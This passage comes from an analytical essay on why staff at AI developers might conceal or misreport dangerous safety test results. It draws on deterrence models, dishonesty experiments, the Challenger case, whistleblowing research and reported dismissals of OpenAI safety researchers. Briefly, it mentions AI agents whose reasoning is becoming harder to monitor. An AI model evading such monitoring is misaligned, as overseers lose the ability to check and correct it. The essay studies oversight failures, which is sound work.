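If there is a 30 per cent chance that reporting will cost her the same $2 million, *rH* is $600,000. Adding her $300,000 gain brings the incentive to conceal to $900,000. If she bears no moral cost, the probability of detection must exceed 45 per cent to deter her. Her employer won't provide that level of detection, so it has to come from outside or from colleagues whom the leaders don't control.

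Even a tester who gains nothing from the launch (*G* = 0) conceals unless *p* is above 30 per cent. That fits cases in which a safety team complies with an order it dislikes.

Tirole's three layers can still describe the situation if the public is the principal. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (Wu, 2010), which argues that Tirole's paper contains an error, describes the principal as the owner, the buyer or, more generally, anyone whom the agent's activity affects. The company is then the agent, and its own reviewers are the supervisors. Regulators who rely on those reviewers are relying on supervisors who work for the company they supervise.

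### Do employees respond to checks?

These predictions depend on people weighing costs and benefits, and some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from telephone call centres. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested whether employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they benefit from it. The callers raised money for charities and could increase their pay by claiming pledges that nobody had made. The researchers varied monitoring between groups of employees and observed how much they cheated.

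A significant fraction of the callers took advantage when monitoring fell, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes at all. The difference was related to how employees felt the company treated them in general, which the basic inequality does not include unless it is part of *m*.

The experiment is useful evidence about safety work because the people were at their ordinary jobs, the cheating was a form of misreporting, and the researchers controlled the monitoring, so they could be fairly sure that the monitoring caused the change in cheating. But the stakes were very different. A caller who invented a pledge gained a little money and could find a similar job if she was fired. A tester at an AI developer has far more to gain and lose, writes a few reports a year instead of making calls all day, and may believe that lives depend on the result. The experiment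 supports a general expectation that some people will cheat more if the company checks less, but not an estimate of what share of safety testers would.

If the workforce is mixed in this way, the average response to more checks may look small. Suppose that 70 of 100 testers would never conceal anything and 30 would do so whenever they expected to gain from it. Raising *p* from 5 to 20 per cent would greatly change the incentives of the 30 but have no effect on the 70. A company that surveyed its staff might conclude from the majority's answers that checks are pointless.

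Monitoring can also do harm. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of the work. Monitoring improved quality only when it came with harsh incentives, but it made the students substantially less punctual with or without them. It didn't affect theft, and 10 per cent of the students stole overall.

That result bears on Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem, in which people neglect whatever the employer doesn't measure. A company that checks only whether the numbers in a safety report match the logs may get accurate numbers but less effort on the parts nobody checks, such as finding new ways to make the model fail. Students on a short job have little loyalty to lose, so the effect on long-serving researchers could be smaller. It could also be larger if they take the checks as an insult.

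### Certainty and severity

In the simple inequality, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but criminologists have good evidence that the effects differ in practice. Nagin concluded in *Deterrence*, a chapter that draws on his 2013 review of the research, that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He specified apprehension because the evidence concerns the chance of being caught, which is only one part of the chance of being punished.

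Nagin relied on five studies in particular to judge what prison threats do:

- A randomised trial of ways to make people pay court fines found that an imminent threat of jail was powerful even when the jail term was short.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one.
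- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- Young people in Florida did not offend detectably less when they turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult punishment put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but there was no convincing evidence that they behaved differently.

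Nagin takes these results to suggest that each additional year of prison deters less than the one before, and that lengthening an already long sentence may add no deterrence. The punishment still has to be unpleasant, but the threat of a short stay in a cell was enough for the people who paid their fines.

In the survey of young men, perceived risk went up but behaviour apparently didn't change, which is evidence against the simple view that greater certainty deters. A rise of 5 points may be too small to matter. In the tester's case, going from 5 to 10 per cent would also change nothing, because both are below her break-even point.

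Becker knew that judges thought the certainty of punishment deterred crime more than its severity. In his model, if the judges are right, offenders must enjoy risk, because a person who dislikes risk responds more to a percentage increase in the punishment than to the same percentage increase in its probability. He cited two early studies of crime across US states that seemed to confirm the judges' view. But Nagin considers research of that type seriously flawed, because crime rates and punishments influence each other. The same is true in the inspection game. If inspectors cut back whenever penalties rise, a comparison of places with high and low penalties will show no effect of penalties, even if every offender fears them.

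Nagin offers a less exotic explanation for the power of certainty, which is that arrest has costs of its own. Friends and family may disapprove, and an employer may lose trust, whatever the court decides later. For an employee, this means that part of *L* arrives as soon as someone finds out. Suppose that $800,000 of the tester's $2 million is damage to her reputation from exposure alone, and she loses the other $1.2 million only if the company acts. With the original chances, there is a 10 per cent probability of exposure and a 5 per cent probability of action, so the expected sanction is

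0.10 × $800,000 + 0.05 × $1,200,000 = $140,000

That is 40 per cent more than before, with no additional checks. But the increase depends on her colleagues disapproving of what she did. If her team is grateful that she saved the launch, exposure inside the company may not hurt her.

According to the police research, officers can deter a crime by standing nearby, without arresting anybody. An independent observer in the room during a test for dangerous capabilities might similarly deter a tester who is tempted to discard a run with bad results.

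*Five Things About Deterrence* (National Institute of Justice, 2016) summarised the 2013 review in even stronger terms, calling the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". That probably holds for employees too, but the evidence is mostly about prison, street crime and young men. Many offenders in those studies had little money or status to lose and may have acted on impulse. A tester who edits a report has days to think about it, which should make her more responsive than a car thief to the severity of the punishment. She is also less likely to have met anyone who was caught, so she has little basis for estimating *p*. The safest conclusion is that a developer whose penalty is already dismissal will deter more by improving its checks than by threatening a harsher penalty.

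### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

To use any of these models, a company needs to know *p*, which it can't work out from a list of exposed violations.

Dyck and colleagues found a way around this for accounting fraud at large US companies. When the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of large listed companies, and all of its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar frauds at these companies. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny couldn't have deterred them.

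The estimate is a ratio of exposure rates. In a hypothetical case, scrutiny exposes fraud at 3 per cent of former Andersen clients, while 1 per cent of other companies have a fraud exposed in the same period. If fraud is equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposes all of it at the Andersen clients, then ordinary checks catch a third of the fraud at the other companies.

The real data gave a best estimate that ordinary scrutiny catches 33 per cent of frauds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45. The rate varied with the definition of fraud. Ordinary scrutiny caught 29 per cent of the securities frauds that auditors reveal, 34 per cent of the misconduct that leads companies to restate their accounts, and 52 per cent of the cases that led to an accounting enforcement release by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues divided the frauds that came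 to light by these rates and estimated that 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent. *Fraud Power Laws* cites a separate estimate that between 10 and 22 per cent of firms misreport annually.

Both assumptions behind the ratio are open to question. Andersen had a bad reputation, so its clients may have been more dishonest than other companies, but the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. The assumption that scrutiny exposed all the fraud is surely too strong. By one estimate the researchers cite, a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept the same audit partner, who moved with them. If the new auditors also missed some fraud, the ordinary detection rate is lower than the ratio suggests, so a third is better read as an upper limit on that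 rate.

Some of the cases counted as fraud may also not have been fraud, because the companies settled the lawsuits before a verdict and no court established intent. Executives have a strong reason to settle, since directors' insurance stops covering them if a court convicts them. An insurer may therefore pay the settlement even when a case comes to light.

This helps explain why a tenth of large companies seem to commit fraud in any year, even though a one in three chance of detection is more than double the 15 per cent that would deter the tester. The executives responsible may also gain far more than $300,000, or underestimate the risk. But a third is the chance that a fraud comes to light at all. The chance that a particular executive is then personally punished is smaller, and *p* in the inequality depends on both.

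The one-third detection rate cannot be assumed to hold for misreported safety results at AI developers. Professional outside auditors inspect accounts under rules developed over decades, and a false profit usually conflicts with a bank balance eventually. Nothing may ever contradict a weak safety evaluation, so the detection rate for safety work could be well below a third. However, a safety team is small and its members understand each other's tests, so a falsified result might be harder to hide from them than a false invoice is from an auditor.

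A developer could use the same method to measure its own detection rate. It would choose old safety reports at random, without warning, and have people from outside the team rerun the tests and read every log. Suppose ordinary checks had found serious misreporting in 2 of every 100 reports, and the intensive review found it in 8 of another 100. The ordinary detection rate would be at most about 25 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be half or double that, but the company would have an estimate of *p* from its own records. Its staff would also know that a report could be reviewed years after they wrote it.

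## Conscience, self-deception and group habit

The tester in Becker's model knows that she is hiding something and, apart from the moral cost *m*, cares only whether she would benefit. Many people won't lie even when they would benefit and nobody could catch them. Others mislead their readers without realising it, and a threat of punishment may have no effect on them.

### Refusing an easy lie

Researchers often study lying with a die. A subject rolls it in private, reports the number and gets more money for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but a large honest group would report each number about equally often, so researchers can measure how much the subjects exaggerate overall.

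*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. Some of the studies used coins or urns instead of dice. On average, subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a roll paid between $1 and $6, for example, people who reported honestly would make $3.50 on average, people who lied as much as possible would make $6, and the average subject would make about $4.09.

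Larger rewards made almost no difference, though the maximum gain ranged from a few cents to $50. That is reassuring, but the $300,000 that tempted the tester in the earlier example is 6,000 times the top of that range. The average also doesn't show how many people lied. It would be the same if about a quarter of the group claimed the maximum and the rest told the truth, and one person may be enough to conceal a safety result.

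To find out why people lie less than they could, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 subjects. In one, a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could see the true outcome. Subjects exaggerated less than when only they knew the outcome, even though a double-blind procedure protected them from any later consequences. In another, the researchers raised the chance of a good draw from 10 to 60 per cent, and the share of people who lied about a bad one rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have drawn well looks less suspicious when many people really have. Someone who minded only the act of lying would not have responded to either change, so the researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

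The wish to look honest may not restrain people much in routine safety testing. If nine in ten danger tests produce reassuring scores, one more won't make colleagues suspicious, so a tester who invents it has little reason to fear their contempt. She has more reason to fear it if they can read the raw results.

### Small lies and a good self-image

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that many people cheat for money, but only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves. A tester like that might drop an inconvenient run and tell herself it was faulty, but she wouldn't invent a score.

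In one of their experiments, subjects solved number puzzles and could exaggerate how many they had solved. Beforehand, some tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others recalled ten books they had read in high school. Those who tried to recall the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles on average, apparently because the moral reminder made it harder to cheat and still feel honest.

The result did not replicate in Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues' *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (2018), which described 25 attempts, all following a plan registered in advance. In the main analysis, which covered 19 attempts and 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The researchers suggested that subjects may now know more about dishonesty research than subjects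 did a decade earlier, according to Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior* (2018). In 2024 the journal that published the original paper attached an expression of concern about whether the paper's results replicate, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

In a related 2012 paper, Mazar, Ariely and three colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a statement of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same five people and two others published six studies that failed to reproduce the laboratory results, according to a post quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021. Its editors explained in *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021) that the researchers who write the blog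 Data Colada had provided evidence to question the validity of the data.

These may not be isolated failures. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 test statistics from 99 articles and estimated that few of the findings would replicate. Of the 61 articles with more than one statistic, 11 had results that looked too good to be true.

There is stronger evidence that people tell small lies. In almost all the six-sided die experiments that Abeler and colleagues collected, subjects claimed the second-highest number more often than chance would produce. The self-image theory can explain this, because claiming a five may feel less like cheating than claiming a six. But a five also looks less suspicious to others, so the wish to seem honest explains the result equally well. The replications tested only the moral reminder, so they neither prove nor refute the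 broader theory. They do undermine the reminder as a remedy, so a developer shouldn't expect much from having testers sign an ethics statement before they write up their results.

### Auditors who believe their own figures

Whether a test run was faulty is often a matter of judgement, so a tester can deceive herself about it more easily than about the number on a die. Auditors make similar judgements when they decide whether a company's accounts follow the rules. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, and called the process moral seduction.

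In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether auditors' judgements depend on who hires them. They gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company itself had hired them and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The auditors hired by the company approved 29 per cent of the accounts, and those working for the investor approved 21 per cent. If the employer made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The company-hired auditors' own valuations were also somewhat more favourable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

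These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the title of their consent form mentioned auditor bias. But the cases were hypothetical, and the experiment can't show whether the auditors believed their answers or just knew what a client would want to hear.

A second experiment separated those possibilities. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a company. Afterwards the advisers privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The experts' figure was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million.

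The advisers knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. The payment scheme made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing from the sale price, favoured their own side. In a third experiment, all the advisers got a flat fee, and the sellers' advisers still put the value about $5 million higher than the buyers' advisers did.

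Three dollars is a weak incentive to overcome a bias, and most of the advisers were young people with no training in valuation. Seeing their own client's figure first may also have influenced them, although the gap remained after the researchers allowed for that. All three experiments come from one team, which included Max Bazerman, a co-author of the retracted signing paper. His part in that paper is not evidence against the work on auditors. *Clusterfake*, a Data Colada post about Francesca Gino's research, questioned another of the signing studies but said that, as far as its writers knew, her co-authors had not helped collect that study's data. The auditor result still needs an independent replication.

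If the result is right, paying safety testers a flat salary removes their financial reason to favour a launch but does not make them neutral. Reforms to auditors' pay have the same limit. A tester who has spent months with the launch team may see a score of 52, notice every possible flaw in the run and sincerely conclude that the true score is lower. She might search much less hard for flaws if the score had been 48. The bias could also run the other way in a team whose standing depends on finding dangers.

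A developer could test whether its staff judge the company's own models more leniently than a rival's. It could give the same ambiguous test logs to two randomly chosen groups, tell one that the model is the company's own and the other that it belongs to a rival, and compare how often each group calls the model dangerous. Since the logs are identical, any consistent difference would have to come from what the groups were told.

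### How warning signs become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. All seven people on board died. Engineers had known about the problem for years. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

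The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her 1996 book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she wrote that engineers and managers together had developed a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". On her account, nobody had to decide to take a reckless risk, because each decision seemed reasonable given the last one and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she used such findings to challenge the common picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who break the law when they expect to gain from it, and urged regulators to focus more on the setting in which people make decisions.

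The presidential commission that investigated the accident, and much of the press, had blamed the managers more directly. As Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises that account, NASA managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode last-minute objections from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. These objections are a problem for Vaughan, because if engineers warned about the cold before the launch, they did not fully share the managers' view that it was safe. Columbia Magazine explains that the engineers lacked the data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe. But that means the managers asked for proof of danger when they could have asked for proof of safety.

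Both accounts could be right about different periods. People at NASA may have come to accept a bad seal over several years, and managers may then have overridden a specific warning in the last hours before launch. A threat of punishment might have stopped the managers that night, but it would have done little to prevent the earlier acceptance of the seal, when hardly anyone thought they were doing anything punishable.

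The nearest thing to a replication of Vaughan's Challenger study is the official investigation into the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which found a similar acceptance of known problems behind both accidents. Vaughan helped with that investigation, however, so it wasn't an independent test of her theory.

A similar drift could happen in safety testing before a launch. Suppose a company requires ten full attempts at a hacking test, and its model would succeed in 20 per cent of attempts. Before one launch, a computer failure leaves time for only eight attempts, and the reviewer accepts eight because the results look clear. Nothing goes wrong, so before the next launch eight seems normal and the team asks to do six.

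| Launch | Attempts | Chance of seeing at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10 | 89% |
| First exception | 8 | 83% |
| Second exception | 6 | 74% |
| Third exception | 5 | 67% |
| Fourth exception | 4 | 59% |

No single exception lowers the chance of noticing the danger by more than about 9 percentage points, but together they lower it by 30. A reviewer who compares each request only with the previous launch will see a series of small changes and can miss that the team now does less than half of the testing the original rule required.

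The clean record that makes each exception look safe is weak evidence of safety. If one model in 20 were dangerous, four launches in a row would turn out fine 81 per cent of the time even without testing. NASA's engineers got most of their hardware back and could look for what had gone wrong, but a developer that misses a dangerous ability may get no sign of it until somebody uses it.

People can object to a rule slipping only if they notice it, so this kind of drift differs from some of the known disputes. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring thought something was wrong. If their account is accurate, the case resembles the commission's version of the Challenger launch more than Vaughan's, because people who had stopped noticing the poor monitoring would not have emailed executives about it.

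Drift can also happen without people copying each other's dishonesty. Abeler and colleagues shifted subjects' beliefs about how often others reported the good outcome by more than 20 percentage points, but this had no significant effect on what the subjects themselves reported. A tester may therefore not start lying just because she thinks others do. But she can easily adopt her team's idea of a proper test, so a thin test doesn't seem dishonest to her.

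### Staying ahead for the sake of safety

An insider may also hide a finding because she thinks doing so is right. She believes that her company is more careful than its rivals and that somebody will build the next powerful model whatever she does. If a delay lets a less careful developer take the lead, that developer will gain the customers, the best researchers and the attention of governments, and her company will have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. On this view, even a correct finding could make the world more dangerous if it delays the launch by two months.

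This reasoning can be sound in some cases. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 2 per cent if the careful company leads and 5 per cent if the rival does, and a delay makes it 10 percentage points more likely that the rival takes the lead. The delay then adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk. The company should launch if doing so without fixing the problem adds only 0.1 points, but wait if it adds a full point.

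But nobody can make that comparison without knowing about the finding. The argument can justify telling the board about the danger and still recommending a launch, whereas hiding the finding leaves the board to decide without information it needs. An insider might reply that the board is too timid or a regulator too slow. She would be trusting her own estimate of the danger, the rival's carelessness and the effect of a delay over the judgement of everyone entitled to check it. She would also be weakening her premise, because a company whose staff hide dangers from its board is less careful than she thinks. Staff at the rival may be reasoning the same way about her company.

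She may be rationalising even if she is sincere, since the advisers in Moore's experiments were biased even in private estimates that they were paid to get right. What she did before the result came in is more informative. If she wrote down in advance how serious a finding would have to be for her to support a delay, and she keeps to that limit, her belief is guiding her decision. She is probably rationalising if she raises the limit each time a test gets close to it. Opposing delays even when her company had a comfortable lead would also suggest rationalisation, because her argument should be much weaker then.

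A company can ask someone with no shares and no part in the launch to read the same evidence and estimate the same three risks. It can also use real events to test the claim that a short delay hands rivals the lead. Anthropic has openly postponed training its next model, and if rivals gain little from the pause, that claim will look weaker. One postponement can't settle the question, since rivals may be slowing down for their own reasons.

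Jacob Coxon's remarks about Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China suggest that people at the company use this reasoning, though he described no hidden findings. A convenient belief can still be true, so evidence that an insider wanted to believe it doesn't prove she was wrong.

### Threats, surveillance and the wish to be honest

Raising the penalty for concealment does little to deter a tester who doesn't think she is concealing anything. She may agree that people who falsify results should lose their jobs, yet never apply that rule to herself. An independent rerun of her test can still find the error, because it doesn't depend on what she intended. So a check may be worth running even if it deters nobody.

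Checks could also weaken the conscience of people who would have been honest without them, an effect economists call crowding out. Suppose a tester would gain $300,000 by hiding a result. Her expected sanction is $100,000 and her moral cost is $250,000, a total of $350,000, so she reports honestly. The company then starts reading her messages, which doubles her chance of being caught and raises the expected sanction to $200,000. If she resents this so much that her moral cost falls to $80,000, the total drops to $280,000 and she now has a reason to hide the result. If her moral cost falls by less than $100,000, she has more reason to be honest than before.

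In the study of students identifying euro coins, monitoring made the students less punctual but not more likely to steal. This partly supports the worry, since they seem to have withdrawn some goodwill without becoming more dishonest. The call-centre experiment is evidence against it. If monitoring had been eroding the callers' honesty, they should have cheated less once it eased, but they cheated more or behaved as before.

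The computerised draws in Abeler and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against crowding out. People lied less when the researchers could see the true outcome, even with no threat of punishment. But the researchers recorded only the outcome of the draw, which is much less intrusive than watching an employee all day, and they had no long relationship with the subjects to damage. The closest equivalent in safety work is software that automatically saves every test run. Reading testers' private messages might also catch some people, but these experiments give no reason to think it would make the others more honest.

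## Whether colleagues report what they see

Software can save every test run, but someone still has to notice when a bad run is missing from the report, and often only a colleague who watched the test could. If she speaks up, the company can dismiss her or pass her over for promotion, while most of the benefit goes to customers, shareholders and the public. She may therefore keep quiet even when speaking up would do far more good than harm.

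### The reporter's choice

Leaving aside any sense of duty, she reports when

*aV* > *rH*

where *a* is the chance that her report gets the problem fixed, *V* is what the fix is worth to her, and *r* and *H* are again the chance and the cost of being punished for reporting.

Suppose a colleague would pay $500,000 to see a hidden danger corrected, and her report has a 30 per cent chance of achieving that. Reporting then has an expected value to her of $150,000. If it also brings a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 million in shares and future pay, its expected cost to her is $200,000, so she stays silent. If the correction would be worth $50 million to everyone together, her silence avoids an expected personal loss of $200,000 but forgoes an expected total benefit of $15 million.

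She would report if the chance of a fix rose above 40 per cent or the chance of punishment fell below 7.5 per cent. A company that punishes nobody for reporting but rarely acts on reports may therefore still receive few of them. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring said nothing changed afterwards. Colleagues who heard about this had reason to lower their estimates of *a*, even if nobody punished the two.

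With the original chances, she would still speak up if silence had a moral cost to her of more than $50,000.

### Waiting for someone else

Now suppose the chance of a fix is 50 per cent, so that reporting is worth $250,000 to her and costs her $200,000. If she is the only witness, she reports. If a colleague saw the same thing and one report is enough, each would prefer the other to take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

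With *n* identical witnesses who can't consult each other, let *x* be the chance that any one of them stays silent. A witness's report matters only if all the others keep quiet, so she is indifferent when

*aVx*ⁿ⁻¹ = *rH*

The table shows the chance that at least one witness reports, for the original cost of $200,000 and for a lower cost of $50,000.

| Witnesses | Someone reports, if it costs $200,000 | Someone reports, if it costs $50,000 |
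|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% |
| 5 | 24% | 87% |
| 25 | 21% | 81% |

At the higher cost, a group of 25 witnesses is about a fifth as likely to report a problem as one witness alone. Real groups probably do better, because people talk to each other and some care more than others. But a manager shouldn't assume that someone would have reported a problem just because many people knew about it.

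A company can make colleagues less likely to wait for each other to report missing runs by making one named person responsible for reporting them. She then knows that nobody else will do it. This fails if she is the one who removed the runs, so the others need a way to report her.

### Anonymity, rewards and joint reports

An anonymous report lowers *r*, though not by much when few people saw the evidence. If only the offender and two colleagues had access to a test run, he has an even chance of guessing which colleague reported him. Anonymity can also lower *a*, because investigators can't question someone they can't reach. In the first example, suppose anonymity cuts the chance of punishment from 10 to 3 per cent and the chance of a fix from 30 to 20 per cent. Reporting is then worth $100,000 and costs $60,000, so she reports. A two-way channel that hid her name would keep more of the benefit.

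A reward gives her more to gain from reporting. In the same example, a payment of $170,000 for any report that leads to a fix would be just enough to make reporting worthwhile. If only the first reporter gets paid, the reward also gives witnesses a reason to report quickly. But it can attract weak or malicious reports, and if the payment grows with the harm, a witness may delay reporting until the harm is greater. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. A hidden safety result may never lead to a penalty, so a similar scheme for AI would need another source of money.

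Reporting together can raise the chance of a fix and lower the chance of punishment. If five testers sign one letter, executives will find it harder to ignore the letter or punish all the signers. With a 60 per cent chance of a fix and a 4 per cent chance of punishment for each signer, reporting has an expected benefit of $300,000 and an expected cost of $80,000 for each. But finding the other four is hard, because the first person to ask around exposes herself to punishment. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a trusted third party keep each report sealed until a second person files one about the same conduct. A sole witness's report would therefore stay sealed permanently.

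AI staff have already found it easier to speak about general policy when many do so together. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Someone reporting a missing test run may not have that support, because there might be only two or three witnesses.

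### Making an investigation less revealing

An offender can also use the company's response to a report to work out who made it. Suppose a manager removes a finding from a committee's papers and only one tester knows. He tells her that he will ruin her career if anyone investigates. If the company investigates only after a report, he will know from any investigation that she talked. As long as she stays silent, he loses nothing by making the threat, because he never has to carry it out.

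Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel showed in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) that a principal who wants to protect an informant has to make their response depend less on what the informant reports. In practice, this means sometimes investigating when nobody has complained, and perhaps not always investigating when somebody has.

Suppose one team in ten contains someone who has filed a report. The company investigates 60 per cent of those teams and 30 per cent of the others, so only about 18 per cent of its investigations follow a report. The manager can still threaten to punish the tester if their team is investigated, but silence now protects her much less, because the team has a 30 per cent chance of being investigated even if nobody reports. He would also sometimes have to punish someone who had said nothing, which takes effort and loses him goodwill.

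Ignoring 40 per cent of reports would be hard to defend when a dangerous model is about to launch. The company could instead investigate every reported team and half of the others. About 18 per cent of investigations would still follow a report, but the company would be investigating 55 per cent of all teams instead of 33 per cent. Random log reviews would catch errors directly, and they would also hide whether anyone had reported a team, provided they looked the same from the outside as investigations that followed a report.

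A field experiment at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh supports the idea. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers by phone about their managers. For some workers, the software recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. Reports of physical harassment nearly quadrupled, from 1.5 per cent under ordinary questioning, and reports of sexual harassment rose almost as much. Removing the workers' team from the record, which is closer to ordinary anonymity, made no significant difference. Answering a survey takes less courage than accusing a manager of hiding a test result. Chassang also helped to develop the theory he was testing. Still, the workers seem to have cared about deniability, as the theory predicts.

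### Who exposed corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, journalists and industry regulators about 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

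Among these employees, 82 per cent of those whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. That is far above the 10 per cent chance of punishment in the example, but the figure covers only people whose companies ended up in a public scandal. Someone who told her manager about a problem and saw it fixed the next week would not appear in the data.

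Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records from NAVEX Global, a company that runs internal hotlines for other firms. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they found that firms whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A one standard deviation increase in reporting was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 per cent less in settlements over three years.

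The study is evidence against treating a rise in reports as bad news, though it doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since well-run firms may both encourage reports and avoid trouble. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a low number of complaints can mean either that nothing is wrong or that threats are keeping people from complaining. A developer's board that praised the safety team for a year without complaints might therefore be rewarding a manager who frightened people out of reporting.

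### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on about 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company and the researchers give incompatible reasons for the dismissals.

In a statement published on 9 October and printed by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what they had disclosed. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. In a separate comment to NPR, republished by KJZZ, the company said that each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations weren't confined to dealings with an outside evaluator. It did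 not describe any particular violation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the outside investigation of the attack. He wrote that the company told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

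Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took that as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, and called the dismissals pretextual. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dismissed researchers wrote in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

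Wang's case differed because the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she once had access to the inbox for work and the IT department had failed to revoke that access. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said she had clicked on the message by accident and told an executive. They also denied leaking a story to the press about new model designs that are harder to monitor, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

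Both accounts are plausible on the public evidence. A company that gives outside evaluators access to secret records needs its staff to follow rules about what to share, including staff who work on safety. But if Korbak's managers told him nothing about what he had done wrong, he couldn't answer the charge, and his colleagues couldn't know what to avoid.

Koch (2026) pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and wrote the article with two other critics of self-regulation. The timing looks bad for OpenAI but proves little, because it is equally consistent with an investigation that happened to finish that week.

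### An earlier dispute and why outsiders can't settle it

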